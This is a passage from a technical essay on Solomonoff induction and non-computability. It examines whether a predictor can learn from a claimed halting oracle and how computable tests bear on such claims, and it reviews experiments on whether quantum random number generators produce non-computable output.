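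Doubling the number of answers raises this bound by only a little over one bit. The total loss still grows without limit, since otherwise h would have positive probability. So M can give a high probability to the next thousand answers all being correct, but its probability that the next k are all correct falls to zero as k grows. Laplace's rule behaves the same way after a long run of black ravens.

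### A page of digits

The objection is stronger if the aliens sell us a page instead of a box. The page lists a thousand binary digits, which they say are the first thousand digits of Ω. We verify the first few by settling which short programs halt, and mathematicians verify more over the next generations, at a decreasing rate. All of them match. A person who gave the aliens some credence at the start becomes more confident in the whole page with each match. But Ω is Martin-Löf random for the uniform measure, so M's probability for its first n digits never exceeds a fixed multiple of 2^(−n). M can therefore save only a fixed total number of bits, over any number of digits, compared with giving every digit a probability of one half. The person seems to know something about the remaining digits that M's predictions don't reflect.

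This comparison is unfair because the person has read the page and M has not. M does give each new digit a probability of about one half if its data consist only of the verified digits. But if the data begin with the text of the page, followed by the results of the checks, a short program can treat the page as random and predict that every check will match it. Suppose this program is 20 bits longer than one that treats the checks as independent coin flips. Each match doubles the odds in its favour, so after 20 matches the two programs have equal weight, and M gives the next match a probability of about 0.75. After 30 matches the odds are about 1,000 to 1, and the probability is about 0.9995. A person who started with a credence of one in a million in the page would reach nearly the same figures.

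A general bound confirms this. The copying program assigns probability 2^(−1,000) to the page together with any number of matching checks, so M's total loss on both is at most 1,000 bits plus a constant. Since the digits of Ω are incompressible, M's loss on the page alone is 1,000 bits, give or take another constant. Its loss on the checks is therefore at most a constant, however many there are.

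A difference remains between the person and M for digits that nobody will ever check. The person believes that digit 900 of Ω matches the page, and this is true or false whether or not anyone finds out. M assigns probabilities only to strings of observations. It can give a high probability to a check of digit 900 matching the page, but it gives none to the sentence "digit 900 of Ω is 1", because that sentence doesn't correspond to any set of observations.

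### Hypotheses as methods of reasoning

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually reply with the regret bound. A reader commenting on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, an online dialogue about the theory, points out that in a game scored by log loss, we need to assume only that M's competitor is computable, not that the universe is. Anyone who follows a computable rule for turning past observations into probabilities is using one of M's hypotheses, ν, and M's total loss is at most K(ν) bits greater than theirs. This bound holds on every sequence, including one produced by a real halting oracle.

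If the shortest program that reproduced a person's predictions had a billion bits, the constant in the bound would let M lose a billion bits more than that person, which makes the bound worthless for a page of a thousand digits. The reply works for the page because the relevant rule, "expect the checks to match", is short.

The reply suggests reading each program as a method of reasoning. Many people instead read each program as a possible world, which makes M seem to assume that the world is computable. A physicist who trusts the box, without any theory of how it works, can write her method as a short program that reads the display, treats it as correct, and predicts accordingly, even if nothing could compute what the display will show. If programs are methods of reasoning, M assumes only that systematic methods of prediction are computable, which is much closer to what Turing originally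 argued for his machines.

Suppose we ask the box about a program that searches for a proof of some conjecture from the axioms of ZFC. If the display shows "never halts", we can predict that nobody will publish such a proof. A hypothesis in M can use the same rule, but it gains little by doing so. M's hypotheses have no time limit, so one of them can search all proofs of up to a billion symbols, which already covers whatever mathematicians are likely to find. A hypothesis can also run any program for a fixed number of steps without the box. For most ordinary data, the box therefore saves computing time, which M ignores, but few bits.

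The box saves many bits if the other data also depend on an unlimited computation. Suppose a signal from space consists of the binary digits of Ω. Before the first digit arrives, we ask the box about a program that adds up 2^(−ℓ(p)) for each program p that has halted, and halts if the total exceeds 1/2. The answer is "halts" exactly when the first digit is 1. A similar question, with a threshold that depends on the digits so far, reveals each later digit. Without the box, M loses about one bit on every digit of the signal. If the box's answers are in the data, M still loses about one bit on each answer, but the next digit of the signal repeats that answer.

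### Two boxes that agree

In the simplest case of this kind, two boxes answer each question in turn. The first box's answers may be non-computable, but the second box always repeats them. Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a computable measure generates the entire sequence. Hutter asked in 2004 whether M would learn such a pattern anyway.

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proved that it does if one normalizes M by dividing its two predictions by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Let f be a computable rule that looks at the past bits and either predicts the next one or abstains. If f makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, then the normalized probabilities of the predicted bits converge to 1, whatever the other bits are.

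The proof compares the programs that follow f with those that depart from it. Since f is computable, we can run a program and stop it at its first departure from f. The program then serves as a self-delimiting description of the finite string that ends there. Hence the total weight of the programs that depart at a given point is at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)), where x is the sequence up to that point. M's probability for x includes the weight of all the programs that go on printing, and 2^(−K(x)) becomes negligible compared with it as x grows.

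The result fails without normalization. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence of copied bits on which M's probability for the copies does not converge to 1, because some of the weight keeps going to programs that stop printing. They note that the probability still stays above some positive constant, so M remains usable.

The fact about 2^(−K(x)) came from a private communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version of its proof. For a computable pattern, the sum of the squared errors of the normalized predictions is finite, so the errors shrink to zero. Their own bound on this sum is exponential in the length of the program for the pattern, but polynomial if the pattern is a rule for classifying inputs that runs within a fixed computable time limit.

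The plain sum of the errors, by contrast, can be infinite. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for some computable patterns, the sum after N observations is infinitely often at least on the order of log N/(log log N)². This expression grows extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 1 for a million observations and about 10 for 2^1,000. The sum can grow this way even for a rule that labels every input 0, if the inputs are chosen to make the errors large. When a program generates the whole sequence, the sum is at most proportional to the program's length. The probability M assigns to the second box being right therefore approaches 1, although M's errors can add up without limit.

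The theorem for copied bits does not extend to the box's answers. A computable predictor can run each program and predict a 1 in h once the program halts, but it can never predict a 0, because it would have to wait forever. It also can't abstain at the 0s, because it would first have to determine that the program never halts. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules like this, which may give no output at all, but they leave the question open.

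### Prediction, belief and decisions

The regret bound applies only to computable competitors, and a person with a genuine halting oracle is not computable. If she consults the oracle in private, she can compute the digits of Ω in advance and beat M by about one bit per digit for as long as the signal lasts. The same would be true of a person whose intuition could do what no program can. A defender of M can reply that the comparison is fair only if both predictors have the same data. If the person announces her prediction before each digit arrives, her announcements become part of M's data, and M learns to copy them as it would copy a second box.

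Whether human reasoning is computable is an empirical question, and evidence about the box bears on it. Our main reason to think that no physical process in a brain exceeds a Turing machine is that no known physical process does. That reason would be weaker if aliens sold halting oracles. In *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, one speaker suggests that nature may contain oracles that we have failed to recognise, and the other replies that the success of computer simulations is evidence against them.

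Good prediction also doesn't guarantee good decisions. What the box is worth to a buyer often depends on observable events. An engineer who wants to know whether a control program will ever shut down can use M's prediction that programs with the display "never halts" keep running. But the regret bound limits M's total loss over a sequence, not its loss at any one step. If the constant is 100 bits, M could give a probability of 2^(−50) to something that then happens. That loss is only 50 bits, half of what the bound allows, but it could ruin anyone who had staked everything on the prediction.

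The critics are right that M leaves out something about belief. A person can believe that the box is right about every program, including those that nobody will ever run, and M can match her predictions without assigning any probability to that belief. As with theories that differ only about what exists, this omission matters to anyone who wants a complete theory of knowledge, because such a theory should cover how confident to be that a halting oracle exists.

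### What a test can expose

No one can check all the box's answers, but some errors are easier to expose than others.

| Display | What exposes it if it is false | What confirms it if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| "never halts" | The program stops | Only a proof, which may not exist |
| "halts" | Only a proof, which may not exist | The program stops |
| "halts after s steps" | The program does not stop at step s | The program stops at step s |

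If the box displays "never halts" for a program that does halt, anyone who runs the program for long enough will discover the error. But if it displays "halts" for a program that runs forever, no one can discover the error just by running the program, because it could always halt later. We can prove that some programs run forever, but no sound and computable method of proof covers all of them. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by running any program while searching for a proof that it never halts.

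*The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions* (Kelly and Schulte, 1995) gives exact definitions of what a computable test can achieve. A test refutes a hypothesis with certainty if, whatever the data, it eventually rejects the hypothesis when the hypothesis is false and never rejects it when it is true. A test refutes a hypothesis in the limit if its verdicts settle permanently on "false" exactly when the hypothesis is false. With refutation in the limit, the tester never learns whether the verdicts have settled.

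The claim that a sequence of yes-or-no answers matches the halting problem is refutable in the limit, but not with certainty. One such test runs all the programs in parallel and keeps a marker on the first "halts" answer that is still unconfirmed. Its verdict is "false" by default. Whenever the marked program stops, the test gives the verdict "true" once and moves the marker to the next unconfirmed "halts". If a program the box labelled "never halts" stops, the verdict is "false" from then on. For a genuine oracle, the marker keeps moving, so "true" keeps coming back. If a "halts" answer is wrong, the marker gets stuck there and the verdict stays "false" forever.

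Refutation with certainty is impossible because it would let us compute the correct answers. To find the answer for program x, we could run the test on all possible lists of n answers, for larger and larger n, and discard those it rejects. Every infinite list with the wrong answer for x is false, so the test rejects it at some finite point. Because each question has only two possible answers, there is a single length by which the test has rejected every list with the wrong answer for x. The remaining lists all have the correct answer for x, so we would have solved the halting problem.

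If the box must also state the number of steps whenever it displays "halts", the claim becomes refutable with certainty. A tester can expose a false "halts after s steps" by running the program for s steps, and a false "never halts" by running it until it stops. The argument about lists no longer works because each question has infinitely many possible answers. The box must, however, finish displaying the number. If it printed the step count one digit at a time, a faulty box could go on printing digits forever, and the tester would never have a complete number to check.

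Kelly and Schulte generalize this use of extra numbers. They construct a hypothesis whose predictions are so far from computable that no formula of arithmetic defines them, yet a program can refute it with certainty. The program does this without deriving the predictions, but it sometimes has to wait for later data before it can detect an error in earlier data.

Kelly and Schulte use this example to criticize Bayesian methods. A Bayesian must give a hypothesis zero probability as soon as the data contradict it. For the box with step counts, a false "never halts" contradicts the claim immediately, even if the program takes a trillion years to stop. A Bayesian would have to solve the halting problem to respond at once, whereas a computable tester can wait for the program to stop. They prove that for their harder hypothesis, no arithmetically definable Bayesian method has probabilities that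 always approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. This result applies to M, which is arithmetically definable because it is limit-computable.

The criticism has less force against M than it may seem. The program that refutes the hypothesis gives no verdict unless it finds an error, so it doesn't justify a person's growing confidence either. Kelly and Schulte also note that each Bayesian method succeeds with probability 1 according to its own prior. A true halting oracle is one of the exceptions for M, because M assigns it probability zero from the start.

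### Look-up tables and other mimics

No test can verify the claim with certainty, with or without step counts, because the next answer could be wrong no matter how many we have checked. Kelly and Schulte credit this argument to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who objected that a review of some cases may leave out one that contradicts the general rule.

One rival hypothesis is that the box contains only a look-up table. Any finite set of correct answers fits into such a table, so the box would pass every check in the set. The table doesn't have to be large, since, as we saw, about 29 bits and a fixed program are enough to reproduce the answers for the first million programs. A second hypothesis is that the box runs each program for an enormous number of steps and displays "never halts" if it hasn't stopped by then. A third is that the box searches for a proof that the program halts,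 up to some maximum length, in a fixed system of axioms. The last two need far more computing power than we have, but neither is a halting oracle.

Turing's argument provides a question that any given mimic gets wrong. For the mimic that searches for proofs, let Q be a program that searches all proofs up to the maximum length for one showing that Q itself halts. If Q finds one, it loops forever, and otherwise it halts. If the axioms prove only truths about halting, Q can't find such a proof, so it halts. The mimic finds no proof either, so it wrongly displays "never halts". But to expose the box this way, we would have to guess its axioms and maximum length, and then run Q to the end. No physical computer could finish running Q for proofs of up to a million symbols.

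As correct answers accumulate, the mimics that would have failed by now drop out of M, and longer ones take their place. If someone gave a genuine oracle positive credence at the start, its odds would rise, as the odds of a continuous law rise when measurements rule out coarser grids. But the correct answers for the first million programs favour a genuine oracle over M's mixture by at most about 29 + c bits, whereas a million correct predictions of coin flips would favour a clairvoyant over chance by a million bits. Mimics that fail only beyond the reach of any feasible test never drop out.

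### Why interactive proofs do not help

Aliens who had solved chess could convince us of it without our examining every game. In an interactive proof, a verifier with modest computing power puts randomly chosen questions to a much more powerful prover. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement with a probability of at least 2/3, while no prover can convince it of a false one with a probability above 1/3. Repeating the procedure makes the chance of error as small as we like. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that such procedures exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. Determining whether White can force a win in a chess game of limited length is one such problem.

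The method turns the statement "White has a move such that for every reply by Black there is a move …" into a long calculation with sums and products, whose result shows whether White can win. The prover states the result, and the verifier removes one layer of the calculation at a time. At each layer, the prover supplies a polynomial that describes how the result depends on one variable. The verifier checks that the polynomial fits the previous claim, picks a random value for the variable, and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there. A prover that started with a false result has to supply a false polynomial to pass this check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d places, so if the verifier picks from p possible values, the false one goes undetected with a probability of at most d/p. At the last layer, the verifier can do the calculation alone.

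No such procedure can certify the box's answers. Suppose one could certify statements of the form "this program never halts". The verifier always finishes, so it tosses finitely many coins and reads a finite part of each reply. An ordinary program with enough time could therefore go through all the possible conversations, find the replies that convince the verifier most often, and calculate the probability that they succeed. The program in the statement never halts if that probability is at least 2/3, and halts if it is at most 1/3, so the ordinary program would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

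The same calculation is possible for chess, but it isn't a problem there, because a computer that can do it can also determine whether White can win. For any interrogation of the box that is sure to end, a sufficiently large ordinary computer can find a best set of replies. The aliens could put such a computer in the box, and it would pass the interrogation at least as often as a genuine halting oracle.

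## A random number generator whose output is said to be non-computable

Companies sell quantum random number generators. A typical one sends photons at a half-silvered mirror and outputs a 0 or a 1 depending on whether each photon passes through or is reflected. Descriptions of these devices often combine the claim that the bits follow a stated probability law, usually that of a fair coin, with the claim that no program could have produced the sequence.

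The claim about the law concerns the process inside the device, while the claim about programs concerns the sequence that comes out. *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes process randomness from product randomness in the same way. A fair coin is a random process, but it could by luck produce a million heads in a row. Data can provide strong evidence against a probability law, even a non-computable one, but no finite amount of data can show whether the whole sequence is computable.

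### Testing a law with a ratio

Suppose that a manufacturer says the bits follow a law μ. After each bit we can consider the ratio M(x)/μ(x), where x is the data so far. The ratio behaves like the capital of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on every bit according to M's predictions, at odds that would be fair if μ were true. In that case, the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. Jean Ville proved a general result of this kind in 1939, and for M it gives

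μ-probability that M(x)/μ(x) ever exceeds 1/α ≤ α.

The proof uses the set of all strings at which the ratio first exceeds 1/α. None of them is the beginning of another, so M's probabilities for them add up to at most 1. For each of them, μ(x) is less than α · M(x), so the μ-probabilities add up to at most α. The argument uses only the fact that μ is a measure, so it also covers laws that no program can compute. Because the bound limits the probability that the ratio ever exceeds 1/α, a tester can check the ratio after every bit and stop whenever she likes.

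For example, the manufacturer might claim that the device is a coin with a bias of 0.7 + r/1,000,000, where r is the non-computable number whose binary digits record which programs halt. We flip the coin 1,000 times and get 600 heads. The Laplace mixture ξ, which averages over all biases, gives these data the probability 600! 400!/1001!. The ratio to the stated law is

ξ(x)/μ(x) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁸.

We can calculate this ratio without knowing any digits of r, because every bias between 0.7 and 0.700001 gives the same value to within about 0.05 per cent. Ville's inequality holds for any measure in the numerator that we choose before seeing the data, so if the stated law were true, the ratio of the Laplace mixture to that law would have at most a 1 in 250 million chance of ever getting this high. With 700 heads, the ratio would have been about 1/28, and the test would not have rejected the law.

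M achieves the same ratio up to the constant factor 2^(−K(ξ)). If K(ξ) is 100 bits, this factor makes M's guarantee useless after 1,000 flips, since 2.5 × 10⁸ is only about 28 bits. If the share of heads stays at 60 per cent, the guaranteed ratio passes 1 after about 3,250 flips and reaches about 2^219 after 10,000. The Laplace mixture alone is better for a tester who suspects a wrong bias, but M covers every other computable alternative as well, including ones the tester hasn't thought of. It also removes the temptation to choose an alternative after seeing the data. A hypothesis that contains the 1,000 observed flips would give them probability 1, but its program is about 1,000 bits long, so M gives it very little weight.

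### Martin-Löf tests

In 1966, Per Martin-Löf defined randomness in a way that generalizes this kind of test. A Martin-Löf test for μ is a series of increasingly strict rejection rules. For each rule n, a program lists certain strings, and the rule rejects every sequence that begins with one of them. Rule n must reject a sequence drawn from μ with probability at most 2^(−n). A sequence fails the test if every rule rejects it. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes all such tests.

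When μ is computable, the ratio M(x)/μ(x) provides a single test that rejects every sequence any other test rejects. Its rule n rejects a sequence as soon as the ratio exceeds 2^n. A program can list the strings where this happens because it can approximate M from below, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of rejection under μ to at most 2^-n.

To see that no other test is stronger, suppose a sequence fails some test with rules R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on. A gambler can stake half a unit on rejection by R₂, a quarter on R₄, an eighth on R₆, and so on. Rejection by R₂ₙ has probability at most 2^(−2n), so a winning bet at fair odds multiplies the stake of 2^(−n) by at least 2^(2n) and returns at least 2^n. Every bet wins on this sequence, so the gambler's capital grows without limit. The betting scheme corresponds to a lower semicomputable semimeasure. M dominates it, so M's ratio to μ also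 grows without limit.

If μ is not computable, Ville's inequality still limits false alarms, but the ratio can miss errors that a test with more information would find. Suppose a device reads the digits of Ω, Chaitin's constant, and adds noise. The manufacturer says that each output bit matches the corresponding digit of Ω with a probability of 60 per cent, but the true probability is 80 per cent. Without the digits of Ω, the output looks like fair coin flips, so M has a log loss of about one bit per digit. The stated law has a loss of only 0.85 bits per digit, so it gives the output a higher probability than M does, and the test never rejects it. A tester who has the digits can compare the stated law with one that says 80 per cent. The 80 per cent law's loss is lower by 0.13 bits per digit, or about 132 bits after 1,000 digits.

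A full test of a non-computable law therefore needs the law as an additional input. Levin worked on tests for general measures in the 1970s, and *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues, 2011) covers tests for whole classes of measures. For a coin with a single non-computable bias, the additional input matters less, because one can estimate the bias from the flips more and more precisely.

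### A computable law that fits just as well

We can reject a non-computable law, but the data can never favour it over every computable law. This is because for any measure μ, any n and any tolerance, some computable measure agrees with μ on the first n bits to within that tolerance.

We can construct a computable neighbour of μ by rounding the probability that μ gives to each of the 2^n strings of length n to a nearby fraction, keeping any zeros and making sure the fractions still add up to 1. The resulting measure is computable because a program can store these fractions in a table, add them up to get the probabilities of shorter strings, and treat all bits after the first n as fair coin flips. If the rounding is fine enough, μ and its computable neighbour give the data almost exactly the same probability, whichever n bits occur, so the data barely change the odds between them.

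The table has over a million entries for n = 20, but a simple law can often be approximated by an even simpler one. For example, a bias of exactly 0.7 can replace the bias of 0.7 + r/1,000,000. The two laws' probabilities for any string of 1,000 flips differ by at most about a third of one per cent.

The argument does not provide a single computable law that agrees with μ forever. Further data can rule out a neighbour that works for the first n bits, just as they can rule out a look-up table in the aliens' black box. Another neighbour will then fit the longer data.

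The neighbours of μ can have so little weight in M that someone who gave μ a positive prior probability would become confident in it. Suppose a law predicts the digits of Ω with certainty and the first 1,000 are correct. The data favour this law over the mixture M by about 1,000 bits. They don't favour it over a program that contains those 1,000 digits, but that program's prior weight is only about 2^(−1,000). Whether to believe the non-computable law therefore depends on its prior weight, which is zero in M.

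This problem doesn't arise for an ordinary quantum generator. The law of a fair coin is computable and has a very short program, so M includes it. If the generator follows this law, M's predictions converge to 1/2, and the posterior weight of the fair coin can be high.

### Whether any program produces the sequence

The probability distribution of fair coin flips is computable, but the sequence of flips is non-computable with probability 1. Someone who accepts that the generator follows this distribution therefore has good reason to accept that its output is non-computable. Anyone who doubts the distribution might try to settle the matter from the bits alone.

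Formal learning theory, which the philosopher Kevin Kelly applied to the philosophy of science, studies what a method can learn from an endless stream of data. The section on the black box used one of its concepts, refutation in the limit, where a tester's verdicts settle permanently on "false" exactly when the hypothesis is false. In verification in the limit, the verdicts settle permanently on "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true. The tester never learns that the verdicts have settled in either case.

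The hypothesis "the data are computable" can be verified in the limit because the computable sequences are countable. Given a list of all of them, a method can keep a marker on the first sequence that agrees with the data so far. It outputs "false" whenever a new bit forces the marker to move, and "true" otherwise. If the data are computable, the marker eventually stops moving and the output stays "true". If they are not, every sequence on the list disagrees with the data at some point, so the marker keeps moving and the method outputs "false" infinitely often.

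No method can refute the hypothesis in the limit, because the computable sequences are also dense, meaning that every finite string is the beginning of one of them. Suppose there were such a method. We could then construct a non-computable sequence that misleads it:

1. Continue the current string with zeros until the method gives the verdict "true". It must do so at some point, because a string followed by zeros forever is computable, and the verdicts must not settle on "false".
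2. Add bits until the string differs from the next sequence on the list of computable sequences.
3. Go back to the first step.

The resulting sequence differs from every computable sequence, so the hypothesis is false. But the method keeps returning to the verdict "true", so it fails to refute the hypothesis. This holds for every method, including those that no program can carry out.

Swapping the verdicts shows that "the data are non-computable" can be refuted in the limit but not verified in the limit. Even with unlimited time, no method of examining the output is guaranteed to settle on the manufacturer's claim if it is true and to avoid settling on it if it is false.

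No program can carry out even the verification described above, because it uses a list of the computable sequences, which no program can produce. A similar argument proves that no computable method can replace it. Every string has a non-computable continuation, on which a correct method would have to output "false" again at some point. A program could therefore search for extensions that make the method output "false" and join them into a computable sequence on which the verdict never settles on "true". If we ask only about programs that run within a known time limit, a program can do the verification, because it can list those programs and move the marker itself.

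A Bayesian can do better in one respect if the prior divides its weight between a fair coin and all programs that print a fixed sequence. If the data come from a fair coin, the combined weight of the programs tends to zero with probability 1. One exception is h, the non-computable sequence of correct answers to the halting problem, whose beginnings have very short descriptions. The programs needed to match h get longer as the data grow, but they still fit far better than the coin does. The Bayesian therefore becomes almost certain that a program produces the data, although no program produces all of h.

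### What M could tell about software bits

Most random numbers in everyday use come from pseudo-random number generators. These programs calculate a long sequence from a short random seed, so their output is always computable. Distinguishing their output from that of quantum devices seems like a practical test for non-computability, and it would be easy for a predictor like M with no limits on computing time.

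The Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, has an internal state of 19,937 bits. If the rest of its program takes 10,000 bits, M loses at most about 30,000 bits on its output, however long the output is. A fair coin loses one bit per output bit, or about 4.3 billion bits on a string of 2^32 bits. The ratio test would therefore start rejecting the coin soon after the first 30,000 bits.

Abbott and colleagues describe a device that secretly prints the binary digits of π, starting from the ten-billionth. Its output would pass all the standard statistical tests. M would still learn to predict it, because a short program can calculate π and skip to the right place. If that program is 300 bits long, M can give the correct next digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 300 times.

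No program can compute M, so experimenters have to use computable substitutes. One option is to test for a specific algorithm, such as the Mersenne Twister, by using it as the alternative to the fair coin. Such a test can show that the output came from that algorithm, but ruling out one algorithm doesn't rule out others.

Another option is Abbott and colleagues' Martin-Löf test, which rejects every computable sequence. The test numbers all programs, and rule n rejects a sequence if, for some e, program e correctly prints its first e + n + 2 bits. For a fair coin, the chance that program e does this is at most 2^(−e−n−2), and these chances add up to at most 2^(−n−1). Every computable sequence has a program that prints all its bits correctly, so every rule rejects it.

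Abbott and colleagues explain that this test is unsuitable for real experiments because its results depend on how we number the programs, and no numbering is natural. Also, changing finitely many bits of a sequence does not change whether it is computable. If we list programs by length, a program of 1,000 bits comes at about position 2^1,000, so it would have to match about 2^1,000 bits before the test rejected the sequence. M gives the same program a weight of 2^-1,000, so about 1,020 matching bits would be enough to reject a fair coin at odds of a million to one, though the program might take arbitrarily long to print them.

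### Quantum bits against software bits

Several experiments have compared long strings from quantum devices with strings from programs. In *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010) collected ten strings of 2^32 bits from each of five sources. Two were quantum devices that use photons and a beam splitter, the commercial Quantis and one built in Vienna. The others were the software packages Maple and Mathematica and the binary digits of π. The team applied five tests. Two of them, one that estimated the entropy of the strings and one that used the bits to detect composite numbers, showed no significant differences between the sources.

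The largest differences appeared in a test of Borel normality, which checks whether all short patterns of bits occur equally often. The average unevenness was between 40,000 and 60,000 for the three computable sources, 207,200 for Quantis and 337,100 for the Vienna device. Calude and colleagues present this as evidence that finite tests can detect the non-computability of quantum bits.

The result is better evidence about the probability law than about computability. In 2^32 flips of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 50,000, which is about as uneven as the software strings were. The quantum strings were less like fair coin flips, presumably because the devices were slightly unbalanced. A program could easily imitate such a bias. An even distribution also doesn't show that a sequence is non-computable. David Champernowne's sequence, which writes out all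 binary strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, ...), is normal in the long run, and a short program can print it. The normality test also found a significant difference between Quantis and the Vienna device, although both are quantum devices.

Later experiments concentrated on tests that use composite numbers, since these are more closely connected with incompressibility. To test whether a number n is composite, the Solovay-Strassen test picks a number i between 1 and n − 1 and checks a simple arithmetical condition. If the condition holds, i is a witness that n is composite. A prime has no witnesses, while for an odd composite number at least half of the possible values of i are witnesses. If none of k random choices is a witness, n is probably prime, and the chance of missing a composite number is at most 2^(−k). Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved in 1978 that the test is always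 right if the choices come from a sufficiently long and incompressible string. Bits generated by a program are highly compressible, so in principle they could do worse.

Abbott and colleagues used four tests based on this idea. Their quantum device was a superconducting circuit with three energy levels. They took 80 strings of 2^26 (about 67 million) bits each from this device and the same number from each of five computable sources, including π and Python's random number generator. Two of the tests showed no significant difference.

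In a third test, Abbott and colleagues counted the bits needed to expose as composite all 246,683 Carmichael numbers of up to 16 digits, which resemble primes in some respects. The quantum bits did better than most of the others. The team then swapped all the 0s and 1s, which can't change whether a sequence is computable. The quantum bits now did worse by about the same amount, so the difference came from a slight excess of one symbol. In the remaining test, the team looked for composite numbers that the bits failed to expose at all. They found some differences for the original bits but none for the swapped ones, and concluded that they had no conclusive evidence of non-computability.

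Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, repeated the four tests with 100 strings of about 1.7 billion bits from each of two quantum devices and four programs. They found no significant difference that pointed to non-computability.

Their experiment also showed that the tests are weak. One of the quantum devices was slow, so each of its strings consisted of 64,000 bits repeated more than 26,000 times. A short program that contains the 64,000 bits can print such a string, and M would soon learn to predict the repetitions. Two of the four tests detected nothing unusual about these strings. A test that can miss this much repetition has little chance of detecting that the output of a good pseudo-random generator comes from a program.

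### A claimed demonstration

In *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?*, Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues (2023) claim to be the first to show experimentally that the output of a quantum device is strongly non-computable. They built an improved version of the three-level device and compared ten strings of 2^32 bits from it with ten from Python's generator and ten from the cryptographic function SHA-3. For each string, they counted how often a block of bits failed to expose a small composite number as composite. Almost all the failures were for 9 and 15.

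| Number | SHA-3 | Python | Quantum device | Rate from Kavulich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 265.6 | 260.1 | 536.4 | 258 |
| 15 | 60.3 | 58.0 | 131.9 | 60 |

The last column shows the average failure rate that Kavulich and colleagues observed for four programs and one quantum device, converted to strings of 2^32 bits. The difference between the new quantum device and either program has a p-value of 0.0047, just under the 0.005 threshold that the team adopted from the earlier study.

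The difference may be real, but non-computability probably didn't cause it. Chaitin and Schwartz's theorem implies that incompressible bits should expose composite numbers more reliably, but the new device's bits failed about twice as often as those from another quantum device and six programs. Agüero Trejo and colleagues argue that failures are so rare that a string needs a large variety of blocks to produce any, so more failures indicate better randomness. This explains why the repeated strings of Kavulich and colleagues produced almost none, but not why the new device differs from the other seven sources, which all had similar failure rates.

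A simple bias could explain it. For the number 9, the test splits each block into groups of three bits, and only the groups 000 and 111 fail to be witnesses. A block fails to show that 9 is composite if about a dozen groups in a row are all 000 or 111. With a fair coin, a group has a one in four chance of being 000 or 111. If 57 per cent of the bits are the same symbol, the chance rises to about 26.5 per cent, enough to double the number of failures. Agüero Trejo and colleagues report that their device identified its three energy levels correctly about 95, 88 and 78 per cent of the time, so some imbalance would not be surprising. They do not report a test with swapped bits, but swapping would have shown little for the number 9, because it only turns 000 into 111 and vice versa. A comparison with software bits that have the same bias as the device would be more useful.

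Agüero Trejo and colleagues agree that no statistical test can decide whether a sequence is computable, and their main argument for non-computability is theoretical. It starts with a theorem of Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker about quantum systems with three or more distinguishable states. A refined version of this theorem shows that if quantum theory gives a measurement result a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the result has no definite value before the measurement. The proof assumes, among other things, that a definite value would not depend on which other compatible measurements one makes at the same time. The theorem does not apply to devices with only two states, such as Quantis.

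To get from indefinite values to non-computability, *Strong Kochen-Specker theorem and incomputability of quantum randomness* (2012) also assumes that if repeated measurements produce a computable sequence, then the results had definite values all along. Together, its assumptions imply that the device never produces a computable sequence, and even that no program can correctly predict infinitely many of its bits. According to the paper, this is stronger than saying the output is non-computable with probability 1.

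The additional strength comes entirely from the added principle. A fair coin could in theory land heads forever, and the principle excludes this by assumption. Since the excluded sequences have a total probability of zero, no finite string of bits becomes more or less probable. As a hypothesis in M, the law is therefore the same measure with or without the principle.

### Bell experiments and hidden programs

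A different kind of experiment challenges the idea that a hidden program determines quantum results. Two people, Alice and Bob, each have a box with a binary input and a binary output. In each round they choose their inputs at random, and they win if their outputs differ when both inputs are 1 and match otherwise. If each box follows a plan that doesn't depend on the other's input, they can win at most 75 per cent of the time. With boxes that measure entangled quantum particles, they can win about 85 per cent of the time. Correlations that exceed such a limit violate a Bell inequality, and physicists have observed them in the laboratory.

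A deterministic model can reproduce these results only if one box's output sometimes depends on the other's input. Alice can't necessarily use this hidden influence to send messages to Bob, because he can't detect it in his outputs unless he knows the mechanism. *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable* (Bendersky, Senno and colleagues, 2016) proves that the influence cannot stay hidden if the mechanism is a program. Suppose Bob's output in round n is B(x, y, n), where x is Alice's input and y is his own. If he knew the program for B, he could look for a round in which B(0, y, n) and B(1, y, n) differ for some y, enter that y, and deduce Alice's input from his output.

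Bob can learn the program by the same method as the tester with the marker. He lists all programs that run within some time limit t and always uses the first one that fits the results so far. If the true program meets the limit, his guesses will be wrong only finitely many times. But he needs to know Alice's inputs to learn from the results, and he never knows when he has found the right program.

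To solve both, Alice and Bob follow a shared schedule that mixes learning rounds with message rounds. In a learning round, they use inputs they agreed on in advance. In a message round, Alice enters a bit of her message, and Bob tries to read it with his current guess. The program that generates the schedule takes more time than the boxes have, so they can't predict which kind of round comes next. From some round on, Bob's guesses are right, and he can read each bit in infinitely many rounds. If the boxes are far enough apart, the message arrives before light could have carried it.

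The theorem applies to a deterministic mechanism that violates a Bell inequality and runs within a time limit that Alice and Bob have guessed correctly. They need the limit because no program can learn all computable functions. Bendersky and colleagues consider a time limit physically reasonable, since a system of mass m can perform at most 2mc²/πħ operations per second, or about 5 × 10^50 for one kilogram. If nobody can send messages in this way, whatever limit they guess, the mechanism is not both deterministic and computable.

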